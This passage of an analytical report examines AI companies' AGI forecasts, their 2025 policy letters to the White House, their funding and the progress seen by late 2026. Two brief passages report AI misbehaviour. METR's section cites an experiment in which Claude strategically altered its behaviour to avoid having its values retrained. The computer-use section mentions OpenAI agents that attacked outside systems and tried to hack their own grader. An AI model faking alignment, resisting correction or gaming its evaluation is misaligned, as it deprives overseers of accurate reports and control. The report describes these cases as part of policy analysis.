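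A near date seems to help OpenAI's argument, made by Lehane (2025), that America would lose the AI race without fair use, because a company two years from building powerful AI cannot negotiate with every publisher. But it also makes licences easier to afford, since investors who expect a company to build powerful AI by 2027 should be willing to pay for its data as well as its chips. The companies would need free data most if AI turned out to be an ordinary business with thin margins. According to American Action Forum, the News Media Alliance, which represents publishers, preferred licensing and thought the courts could handle disputes over AI as they had handled those over earlier technologies. A judge deciding on fair use considers, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original work, which has little to do with the year in which AI will match a Nobel laureate.

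The case for federal purchasing doesn't depend on a forecast, because AI already on sale can save the government money. A near date for powerful AI strengthens the case for quicker security approvals. At the 12 to 18 months Lehane described, an agency that applied in March 2025 would have waited until between March and September 2026, and by then the company would probably have released a better model. For the same reason, a near date weakens the case for long contracts tied to one model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that government use of AI could expose data and attract hackers, which is a reason for care whatever the date.

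### Ranking the requests

The table lists the requests in order of how much the forecast supports them, starting with the most supported. The order of the last two is debatable, since a near date strengthens the case for each in some ways and weakens it in others.

| Request | Powerful AI in 2027 | In 2035 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on sales of finished chips | Very valuable | Doubtful; may speed up Chinese chipmaking | Mostly lost sales |
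| 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Urgent, but nearly impossible | No need for the deadline; faster permits very useful | No need for the deadline; faster permits still useful |
| Government testing | Urgent | Worth starting early | Cheap and somewhat useful |
| Faster federal purchasing | Somewhat more urgent | Worthwhile for the savings | Worthwhile for the savings |
| Fair use | Little time to negotiate, but licences easier to afford | Depends on copyright law | Depends on copyright law |
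| Preemption | Could leave no rules in place | Better, if Congress passes its own law | Depends on what state rules cost |

Anthropic asked only for the first four. A company that believed its own forecast would want these, except for a power target that Anthropic could hardly have expected the country to meet. OpenAI's claim that the industry was approaching AGI added little to its requests for preemption and fair use, but it may have made officials more receptive to everything that followed. That would support the accusation that OpenAI used the claim selectively, though it would not show that OpenAI disbelieved the claim.

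The ranking doesn't show whether a company's forecast shaped its requests or its interests shaped its forecast. A company that expected powerful AI in 2027 would want chip controls, but a company that wanted chip controls to hold back Chinese competitors would also have a reason to predict powerful AI in 2027, and the two would write similar letters. The Institute for Progress provides a partial check because it trains no frontier models and still asked for tighter chip controls, more electricity for AI and government testing, without giving a date. Anthropic could have made the same requests without its forecast, though its case for chip controls would have been weaker.

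## Whether the forecasts follow the companies' commercial interests

A company could have sent the White House the same letter whether it believed its forecast or only wanted to promote its business. Telling the difference requires looking at when the companies were raising money, what they told investors, what groups with no AI to sell told the same officials, and what the companies gave up for their stated beliefs.

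### Funding during the comment period

Both companies were raising money around the time they wrote to the White House. Anthropic (2025) announced on 3 March that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and it filed its letter three days later. According to DatacenterDynamics, Google had invested another $1 billion in Anthropic in January, the same month Amodei published his op-ed and his DeepSeek essay.

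OpenAI's funding round was larger and took longer. The Japanese group SoftBank was already in talks in January to lead it, at a valuation of $300 billion (Pardesi, 2025, *OpenAI close to finalizing $40 billion SoftBank-led funding, Bloomberg News reports*). OpenAI announced the deal 18 days after Lehane's letter.

| Date in 2025 | Statement about timing | Money |
|---|---|---|
| January | Altman is "confident we know how to build AGI"; Amodei expects AI smarter than almost everyone in 2026 or 2027 | Google invests $1 billion in Anthropic; SoftBank and OpenAI discuss a $300 billion valuation |
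| 3 March | – | Anthropic raises $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion |
| 6 March | Anthropic's letter: as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | – |
| 13 March | OpenAI's letter: "approaches" AGI | OpenAI's round not yet final |
| 31 March | OpenAI's funding announcement: "toward AGI", no date | OpenAI raises $40 billion at $300 billion |
| 8 May | Altman's Senate statement: AGI by January 2029 | – |

This gives both companies a motive, but the letters probably brought in no money. Anthropic announced its funding round before it filed its letter. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion both in the January talks and at the end of March, so its letter did not raise the price. Investors putting in billions can also ask for accounts and product plans, so they are unlikely to rely on a public comment to a government office.

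The executives' January statements are more plausible examples of forecasts that followed commercial interests. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's valuation had almost doubled from $157 billion the previous October, and Altman made his confident claim about AGI as the new funding round was taking shape. But in the same month he told excited fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, which does not fit well with an effort to raise the share price.

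The clearest overlap between OpenAI's fundraising and its requests to the government is computing infrastructure. TheWrap's *OpenAI Valued at $300 Billion After Record-Setting Funding Round* cites a CNBC report that $18 billion of the $40 billion round would go to OpenAI's share of Stargate. Lehane's letter asked for tax credits, loans and advance purchases of computing power. OpenAI was therefore asking the government to reduce the risk of projects like the one its investors were about to fund, and it would have wanted that help regardless of how soon AGI arrived.

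Critics can also find a funding round near almost any forecast, because the companies raise money so often. Anthropic (2025) announced another $13 billion in September, at a valuation of $183 billion. It raised more in February 2026, and in May Anthropic (2026) announced $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It disclosed on 1 June that it was moving towards a stock market listing, and filed its public registration document in October. No day from January 2025 to October 2026 was much more than three months from one of these events, so a forecast's closeness to a funding round is weak evidence that it followed the company's commercial interests.

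Amodei's dates hardly moved earlier when Anthropic needed money, though such a shift would have been stronger evidence of a commercial motive. His earliest date stayed at about 2026 or 2027 from October 2024 to January 2026, while Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September 2025 alone. In June 2026, with the listing under way, he made the claim conditional and pointed to mid-2027 to mid-2028. An executive trying to excite share buyers would more likely have made a firmer claim with an earlier date.

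The same dates can also be read less favourably, as a sign that the forecast keeps moving back, which suits a company that has to keep raising money. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be one to two years away, and in June he still wrote of a year or two. But five months is too short to tell whether the forecast is moving back or is just vague, as forecasts often are.

OpenAI also still needs money. In March it closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026), and two months later it filed confidentially for its own stock market listing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company had been losing more money than it makes, and quoted an analyst who saw few other places for it to find the capital. Altman had softened his language about superintelligence in April, just after the March round. A reduced need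 to excite investors may not explain the change, since OpenAI was about to ask the public for money.

### What the founders said earlier, and what they told investors

Commercial interest would be a poor explanation for executives' forecasts if they had given the same dates before they had anything to sell. The evidence is mixed. The best example of such an early forecast is from Shane Legg, who in 2011, long before the AI boom, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That is close to the dates his co-founder Demis Hassabis gave in 2025, so Google DeepMind's leaders do not seem to have shortened their forecasts much as money came into the field.

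OpenAI's leaders shortened their forecasts as the company grew more valuable. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2016 Brockman told the Senate that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. By 2025, when OpenAI had become one of the world's most valuable private companies, Altman expected AGI within four years. But AI also improved enormously over that period, so an honest forecaster would have shortened the estimate too.

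OpenAI's public statements in 2025 do not fit the idea that the dates were mainly for investors. In OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), the company told the world that the $40 billion would help "pave the way toward AGI". It named no year. Altman gave his most definite forecast five weeks after that round closed, in written testimony to senators. (Investors may well have heard dates in private meetings, and those would be better evidence than any press release.)

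Anthropic's listing provides a stricter comparison. To sell shares to the American public, a company must first file a registration document called an S-1, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei has told officials much the same. The warning is only weak evidence that he believes it, because lawyers list even remote dangers as risk factors to protect the company from lawsuits.

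Mowshowitz had criticised Anthropic's 2025 letter for pushing existential risk aside. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complained that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as mostly routine. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A month earlier, Amodei had written publicly that AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

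Investors did hear clearly about the speed of progress, although none of Mowshowitz's ten main points about Anthropic's filing concerns a date for powerful AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei told officials in June that automated AI research was one of four dangers that an independent evaluator should test for. Both statements rest on the belief that AI will soon be able to do this work. Anthropic presented that prospect to investors mainly as a source of profit and to officials mainly as a source of danger. This is selective, but the shared belief counts against the idea that executives invented fast progress for Washington.

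### From licensing to preemption

OpenAI's requests have changed far more than its forecasts. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models. By March 2025 OpenAI wanted companies that volunteered for federal testing to be exempt from state rules on frontier models.

OpenAI itself said that AGI had come closer between 2023 and 2025. If the danger had been its main reason for wanting licences, its case for them should have been stronger in 2025. OpenAI could answer that the new administration would never have accepted licensing, and that one weak federal scheme was better than fifty different state ones. The first point is plausible, but it does not explain why OpenAI asked for relief from state rules.

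Critics can explain OpenAI's requests for licensing and for preemption by self-interest. Licensing would have kept small competitors out when OpenAI was well ahead, and preemption would have cut its costs when rivals were catching up. But an explanation that fits opposite requests is very hard to disprove. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman changed direction again and proposed limits on how capable AI may become. OpenAI kept saying throughout that very powerful AI was coming. The political climate and the company's circumstances seem to have affected its requests more than its forecast did.

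### Groups with no AI to sell

Several nonprofits answered the same White House notice. If the companies predicted near dates because of commercial interest, these nonprofits should have given later dates or none. Only the Institute for Progress did not address when powerful AI would arrive at all.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based its forecast partly on measurements. It reported in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) that, over five years, the tasks AI could complete on its own had grown from ones that would take a human expert a few seconds to ones that would take more than 30 minutes. If "a few seconds" means five, that is a 360-fold increase. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or some 330 times 30 minutes, so another five years at the same pace would bring AI to month-long tasks by early 2030. METR drew the same conclusion from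 its trend line. It also reported that AI had matched the 37th percentile of human experts on a set of AI research tasks.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) gave timelines at least as aggressive as any in Anthropic's letter. The think tank cited forecasts of AI that could replace much of the work people do at a computer "as early as 2026". It put "strong" AGI, including robots that could assemble a car from written instructions, at 2030. It also wrote that AI seemed likely to surpass people in most intellectual fields within a year or two.

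Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, was the most cautious of the organizations that mentioned timing. It wrote that companies might spend over a trillion dollars in the next four years on more powerful systems, "possibly" including AGI.

| Organisation | When | Chips | Testing and oversight | Energy | Fair use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Month-long tasks by about 2030 | No request | Federal standards for tests; prepare for required reporting and outside oversight | No request | No request |
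| Foundation for American Innovation | Weaker AGI from 2026, strong AGI in 2030 | Restrict the H20 and the similar B20 | Keep the AI Safety Institute; required disclosure for the most advanced models | Zones for clusters of 5 gigawatts or more | Defend it |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AGI possibly by 2029 | Keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule | Strengthen the institute; require weapons safeguards from government contractors | Faster permits | No request |
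| Institute for Progress | No date | Restrict the H20 | Give the institute a national security mission | Zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts | No request |

None of the four asked for preemption. They wanted much of what Anthropic wanted on chips, testing and power, though none had a model to sell. A group can therefore predict a near date or make Anthropic's main requests without a commercial interest. OpenAI's requests had less support among the four. Only the Foundation for American Innovation shared the company's wish for fair use, which the think tank also called a matter of national security.

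Some nonprofits went further than Anthropic. METR devoted a section to the danger that AI systems could end up with harmful goals, hide them, and resist correction, a subject Anthropic had covered only by proposing one study. As evidence, METR cited an experiment by Redwood Research and Anthropic in which Claude was told that its training would change its values, and it strategically changed its behaviour to avoid this. Anthropic had helped produce this evidence but left it out, while METR, an outside group with less to lose, presented it to the same officials. The Institute for Progress wanted a research programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project to find out how AI models work inside. It also proposed special zones where companies would have to accept strict security in return for faster permits.

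These groups are not fully independent of the companies, however. METR had tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with their developers. It also quoted as evidence Altman's claim to know how to build AGI and Amodei's forecast from the DeepSeek essay, without naming either man. An official who read all three texts might have counted METR's as a third forecast, when it repeated the executives' two forecasts and added a measurement.

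Funding could also link the groups to AI companies. None of the four groups named its funders in its letter, and the notice included no request to do so. Officials could not tell from the letters whether any of the four had received money from AI companies or from a funder with links to them, such as Open Philanthropy.

Who becomes the head of an AI company may also bias the forecasts, and none of these comparisons would catch it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, argues that AI companies end up with leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and also stand to gain enormously from it. Such a leader could be sincere and give every audience the same date. The forecasts could still skew early, because someone who expected AGI in 2060 would be less likely to found an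 AI company in 2021 and less able to raise billions for it. The nonprofits probably have a similar bias, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI policy.

### What the companies gave up

People usually believe a claim more readily when acting on it goes against the speaker's interests. Anthropic can point to several examples, but most of them concern its values rather than when powerful AI will arrive.

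Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies is consistent with Amodei's view that China should not have powerful AI. The policy may also help Anthropic commercially, because it makes Claude harder for Chinese developers to imitate and makes it easier for the company to ask Washington for tighter chip controls. Giving up those sales would be more convincing evidence of its sincerity if the policy had hurt Anthropic without also hurting its competitors.

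The dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as a business decision. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

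Anthropic's defence contract was worth $200 million, less than 0.5% of its annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026. The company could afford to lose it, and a public stand against surveillance may attract customers and engineers. But a supply-chain designation can cost far more than one contract because it may scare off other government contractors. Nolan lists the Pentagon among the risks that Anthropic described to investors. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses over how people use its models, but it doesn't show that the company expects powerful AI by 2027.

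The labs' spending on computing power is more relevant. Clark cited it in 2025 as proof that the labs believed their forecasts, and it has since grown. Mowshowitz estimates from the S-1 that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. The company had $131 billion on hand, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Spread over five years, the commitments would cost $160 billion a year, more than twice that annual revenue. Managers who privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts.

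That is probably the best evidence against the accusation that Anthropic's executives do not believe what they say about progress. It does not rule out bias, since an overconfident company would sign the same contracts. Like the earlier spending, it also does not confirm a particular date.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model also put it at some commercial disadvantage, since rivals were catching up. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later it delayed on its own. Six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thought researchers could put to good use, but it was more than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing.

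Anthropic's ownership structure makes acts like these easier. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share with no right to profits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of the board. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force the founders to exaggerate. But the arrangement also leaves few people able to stop the founders if they are wrong about AI or influenced by their own stakes in the company.

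### Lobbying and the evidence in public comments

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against current regulation, and cites examples of political groups and of one AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Such spending shows that a company cares about policy, but it is little evidence of whether the company believes its forecasts, because a company that truly expected AGI in two years would have even more reason to spend.

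People who share a forecast of very powerful AI within a few years are funding opposite policies, so the forecast alone does not determine which side someone takes. Brockman has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a group that supports such rules.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured what companies put into letters like these. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related federal proposals and requests for information. Removing comments shorter than two pages, near-copies from organised campaigns and some other material left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

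Tran and colleagues were testing for information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Their results suggest the opposite. At equal length, universities and civil society groups cited about 2.3 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. The researchers suggest that companies depend more on assertion or on their own authority.

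Anthropic's letter supported its forecast of when powerful AI would arrive by referring readers to an essay by its own chief executive. Other commenters also cite themselves. Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but the paper's figures contradict this. About 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities.

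The study by Tran and colleagues offers limited evidence about the forecasts because it counted citations and did not record whether a comment predicted AGI. A letter with a careful forecast could therefore score the same as one with no forecast. The 709 business comments came from companies of every kind, so any pattern specific to the few frontier labs would be hard to see. The researchers also did not examine why commenters cited a source or whether officials took any notice of it.

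## How the forecasts compare with AI progress by late 2026

Anthropic published two forecasts of powerful AI on 6 March 2025. Its letter gave only an earliest date, "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", so a late arrival would not refute that forecast. In its web post, Anthropic said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. This firmer forecast will be wrong if they have not arrived by about the middle of 2027.

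Amodei may no longer expect the forecast to come true. In June 2026 he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. That means mid-2027 at the earliest, which is about when the period given in the web post ends. He has since reported faster progress but has not given a new date.

Anthropic's firmer statement that powerful AI "will" be built by January 2029 has two years left, as does Altman's forecast of AGI by the same month. Lehane's claim that the industry "approaches" AGI can't be scored because it has no date.

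### How much of the definition AI has met

Anthropic's definition requires AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but AI has reached that level in the field, at least at solving problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for a result of this kind was about 2054.

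In computer science, Anthropic was already using AI for 90% of the programming behind its products in January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In September Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main reason for the recent acceleration. AI that speeds up AI research is doing at least some of the work of leading computer scientists, although writing most of a company's code is not the same as making prize-winning discoveries.

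Biology is further behind. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, reported in February 2026 that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier Google DeepMind system, at predicting how drugs bind to proteins in the hardest cases. But in October the company was still preparing to apply for its first human trial, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if AI produces a biological theory quickly, the experiments needed to test it take months or years. Whether AI has reached the standard in engineering depends largely on whether "engineering" means writing software or building physical things such as bridges.

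AI mastered mathematics and programming first partly because a computer can often check the answers. This lets a company reward a model automatically for getting them right, as DeepSeek did with R1. Ability in these fields might therefore not carry over to judgement about messier questions.

Forecasting is a useful test of AI because nobody can check a prediction when it is made. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, a gap too small to tell from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes slightly further, saying that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on standard questions. He adds that researchers still need to find out how well it does on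 other kinds, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

So AI has clearly met Anthropic's standard in mathematics and arguably in computer science, but the standard covers "most disciplines." Hassabis has proposed a harder test. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that in February 2026 he suggested giving an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905. The AI would have to find the question as well as answer it, whereas a model that solves a Millennium problem is given the question.

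**Using a computer.** Anthropic's definition of powerful AI also requires it to handle every interface that a person doing digital work uses. Models can process text, audio and video, move a mouse, type and browse the internet, so they have each ability on the company's list. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems and tried to hack their own grader were alarmingly good at navigating networks. It is still doubtful that models can handle every interface, because a model that operates a browser well can get stuck in an old payroll program.

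**Working alone.** Anthropic wrote that powerful AI would work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks. METR measures something related, which is how long a task can take a skilled person and still be completed by AI 80% of the time. That figure reached three hours in April 2026. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October thought the forecast was on track.

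If the figure does double from three hours to six between April and December, it is doubling every eight months. Getting from six hours to a 40-hour working week takes another 2.7 doublings:

2.7 × 8 months ≈ 22 months

AI would then be able to complete week-long tasks with 80% reliability around October 2028, or sooner if the acceleration Amodei describes continues. AI can already finish many longer tasks, but it fails at them more often.

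METR's measure also differs from Anthropic's because it records how long a person would need to do a task, while Anthropic described how long the AI itself keeps working. If a model finishes a three-hour job in 20 minutes, that doesn't show it can keep working for three hours. Measured by how long the work would take a person, AI has met the standard for hours but not yet, at 80% reliability, for days or weeks.

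The definition's last requirement is that AI can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools. Success in mathematics, programming or forecasting is not evidence that it can, because none of them requires AI to move anything in the physical world.

The cloning method that OpenAI reported in 2025 shows that AI can help design an experiment, but not that it can run the equipment. Anthropic also described a single kind of system with all four properties, so a robot built for one factory job and a separate language model that proves theorems would not meet that description together.

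AI in December 2026 therefore meets part of the letter's definition, and more of it than most experts thought possible by now. It is probably further from meeting Redwood Research's stricter test, which requires AI to be able to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs in July 2027. Of Redwood's three criteria, AI seems closest to meeting the one that requires it to run AI research with virtually no human help.

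### Power, prices and benchmarks

Anthropic's electricity forecasts have been the least accurate so far. Its letter gave 2027 as the date for both the five-gigawatt training cluster and the 50 gigawatts. By July 2025 the company had moved both to 2028 and expected training runs of only two gigawatts in 2027. On that schedule, neither of the letter's figures will be reached in 2027.

The results of 2026 presumably came from clusters smaller than the two gigawatts that Anthropic expected for 2027. If so, AI has become very capable with much less power than the letter assumed, which weakens the case for building 50 gigawatts so quickly. (Companies also need power to run finished models for their customers, and that demand could still grow as fast as Anthropic expected.)

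*Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a set of notes on an early 2026 interview, gives a reason a company might build less than its own forecast implies. If it buys computing power a year too early, it can go bankrupt even if it was right about where AI was heading. A chief executive who publicly expects powerful AI in 2027 may therefore sensibly order data centres for 2028.

Anthropic also expected larger and more visible economic effects to begin in 2025. Todd finds no large effect on headline measures such as GDP and employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. The effect on AI companies' own revenue has been enormous, but the letter was about the wider economy, so this forecast was too early. Fortune (2026) similarly judged Amodei largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities but less reliable about their impact.

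OpenAI's claim that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year is roughly right about the direction, but the rate is hard to confirm. Altman later gave a figure that agrees with it, but he runs OpenAI. One outside example is DeepSeek's R1, which was priced about 27 times lower than OpenAI's comparable o1. Amodei's comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a fall of only about sixfold a year. The rate also varies greatly between products, and a customer who needs the newest model may see no fall at all.

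The claim that AI now masters new benchmarks within one or two years has proved more accurate. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. AI solved 40% of them by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, 22 months after the release. FrontierMath is also a fairer test than Lehane's unnamed benchmarks, because forecasters were making predictions about it in 2025, when AI was still far from solving it, so it can't have been picked because AI had already mastered it.

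### Whether the horizon has moved

The table converts each executive's statement into calendar dates. The executives use different terms, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Executive | When | Statement | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | 2026 at the earliest |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost everyone, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | 2026–2027 |
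| Amodei | January 2026 | Perhaps one to two years away | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | One to three years; 90% within a decade | Early 2027 to early 2029 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away | About 2030–2038 |
| Altman | May 2025 | AGI during Trump's term | By January 2029 |
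| Altman | 2026 | More cognitive capacity inside data centres than outside | By late 2028 |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

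Between January 2025 and June 2026, the middle of Amodei's forecast range for powerful AI moved from the start of 2027 to the end of 2027. The forecast slipped by 12 months in about 17, so powerful AI came only about five months closer by his estimate. This calculation is rough because it relies on the loose phrase "a year or two longer", and he made the June statement before he noticed the summer's acceleration.

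Amodei would probably not regard the slip as a failure. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That error is modest over a decade, but it is as wide as the whole range in most of his forecasts, and a two-year delay would matter to an official who had planned around late 2026.

Hassabis appears to have moved the other way. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, and several Chinese outlets reported that he shortened his forecast in an October interview with the Wall Street Journal. His earliest date was about eight months sooner than in June, and his latest about 20 months sooner. But his dates are close to those he gave in January 2025, when he said three to five years. Almost two years later, he says two to three. His March 2025 forecast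 looks like the exception.

Altman changed what he was forecasting, from superintelligence to AGI to cognitive capacity, so his dates are not revisions of a single forecast. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis now all point to dates between 2027 and 2029. In March 2025, Anthropic's earliest date and Hassabis's latest were about nine years apart. The gap narrowed mainly because Hassabis returned to earlier dates, and slightly because Amodei's moved later.

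### Who forecast AI progress best

Todd compared predictions with results over the 18 months to October 2026 and checked whether each figure was too low, too high or about right. He used the estimates that experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) gave to the LEAP forecasting panel, which he joined in August 2025. He also used a survey of AI researchers, his own articles and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

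| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
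| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that when leaders predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been pretty accurate. Even *AI 2027* was not far off overall, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

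The forecasts were low partly because people misread benchmark scores. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a model gain two percentage points in a year and expects two more the next year will forecast far too little progress. Todd had also hedged between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, and the faster one continued.

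The forecasts in the ranking are not fully comparable, because panel members answered set questions with numbers, while company leaders usually make predictions in essays and interviews, often without a probability. Todd also relied heavily on his own forecasts, though he reports his misses, including a revenue estimate of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reported much worse results in August. It had settled five of the 12 prominent predictions it tracks and counted four of those five as wrong. The four include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be more extreme than average, and five cases are too few to rank anyone.

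The two scorings can be reconciled because the Ledger gives no credit for predictions that come true late, and Todd faulted the leaders' predictions for coming true late. AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026, so Amodei's forecast was nearly on time for his own company but wrong for everyone else.

Todd's rule gives a range for Anthropic's forecast too, although he drew it from much shorter predictions. In March 2025 the company expected powerful AI in about 22 months. If it takes one to three times that long, as the rule suggests, powerful AI should arrive between January 2027 and September 2030, with the middle of the range in November 2028.

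### Accuracy and motive

A company can profit from a forecast that turns out to be right, and a wrong forecast wouldn't prove that the company acted in bad faith. Anthropic has the same interest in attracting investors and customers whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2030.

Suppose a critic thinks it equally likely that an executive is sincere or is only selling. Suppose also that sincere executives' forecasts come true 60% of the time and sellers' forecasts 40%. One correct forecast raises the chance that the executive is sincere from 50% to 60%:

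0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6

Five correct forecasts in a row would raise it to 88%. But if AI improves quickly enough, a seller who always names an early date may be right as often as a sincere expert, and then no number of correct forecasts can tell them apart. The period Todd scored was like this, because anyone who leaned towards fast progress did well, whatever their reason.

Executives also have some control over whether their predictions come true. When Altman told the Senate that OpenAI would release software engineering tools in 2025, he was describing his own company's plans. Amodei can decide how much of Anthropic's code to have AI write. Being right about such things shows that they know their own companies, as we would expect of any chief executive, whatever their motives.

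Critics have accused the leaders of letting commercial interest bias their beliefs. The gap between the leaders' dates and those of outside experts is now weak evidence of such bias, because the outsiders made the larger errors over the 18 months. The leaders were still too optimistic, which is consistent with commercial bias, but people who plan difficult projects also tend to underestimate how long they will take.

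Companies with similar forecasts can use them to argue for different policies. Hassabis and Amodei now give dates only a year or two apart, but Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that laws written before people understand the technology would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. If AGI arrives in 2028, both forecasts will have been fairly accurate, but officials will still have to decide which of the two men drew the right conclusion about regulation.

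## What the US government adopted and rejected

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after the comment period closed. The plan included much of what the companies had asked for on electricity, federal purchasing and open models. Chip policy, where the prediction that powerful AI was near mattered most, changed direction several times. The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 five weeks after Anthropic asked it to, dropped the restriction three months later, and by the end of 2025 had agreed to allow sales of a stronger chip.

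### A plan without a date

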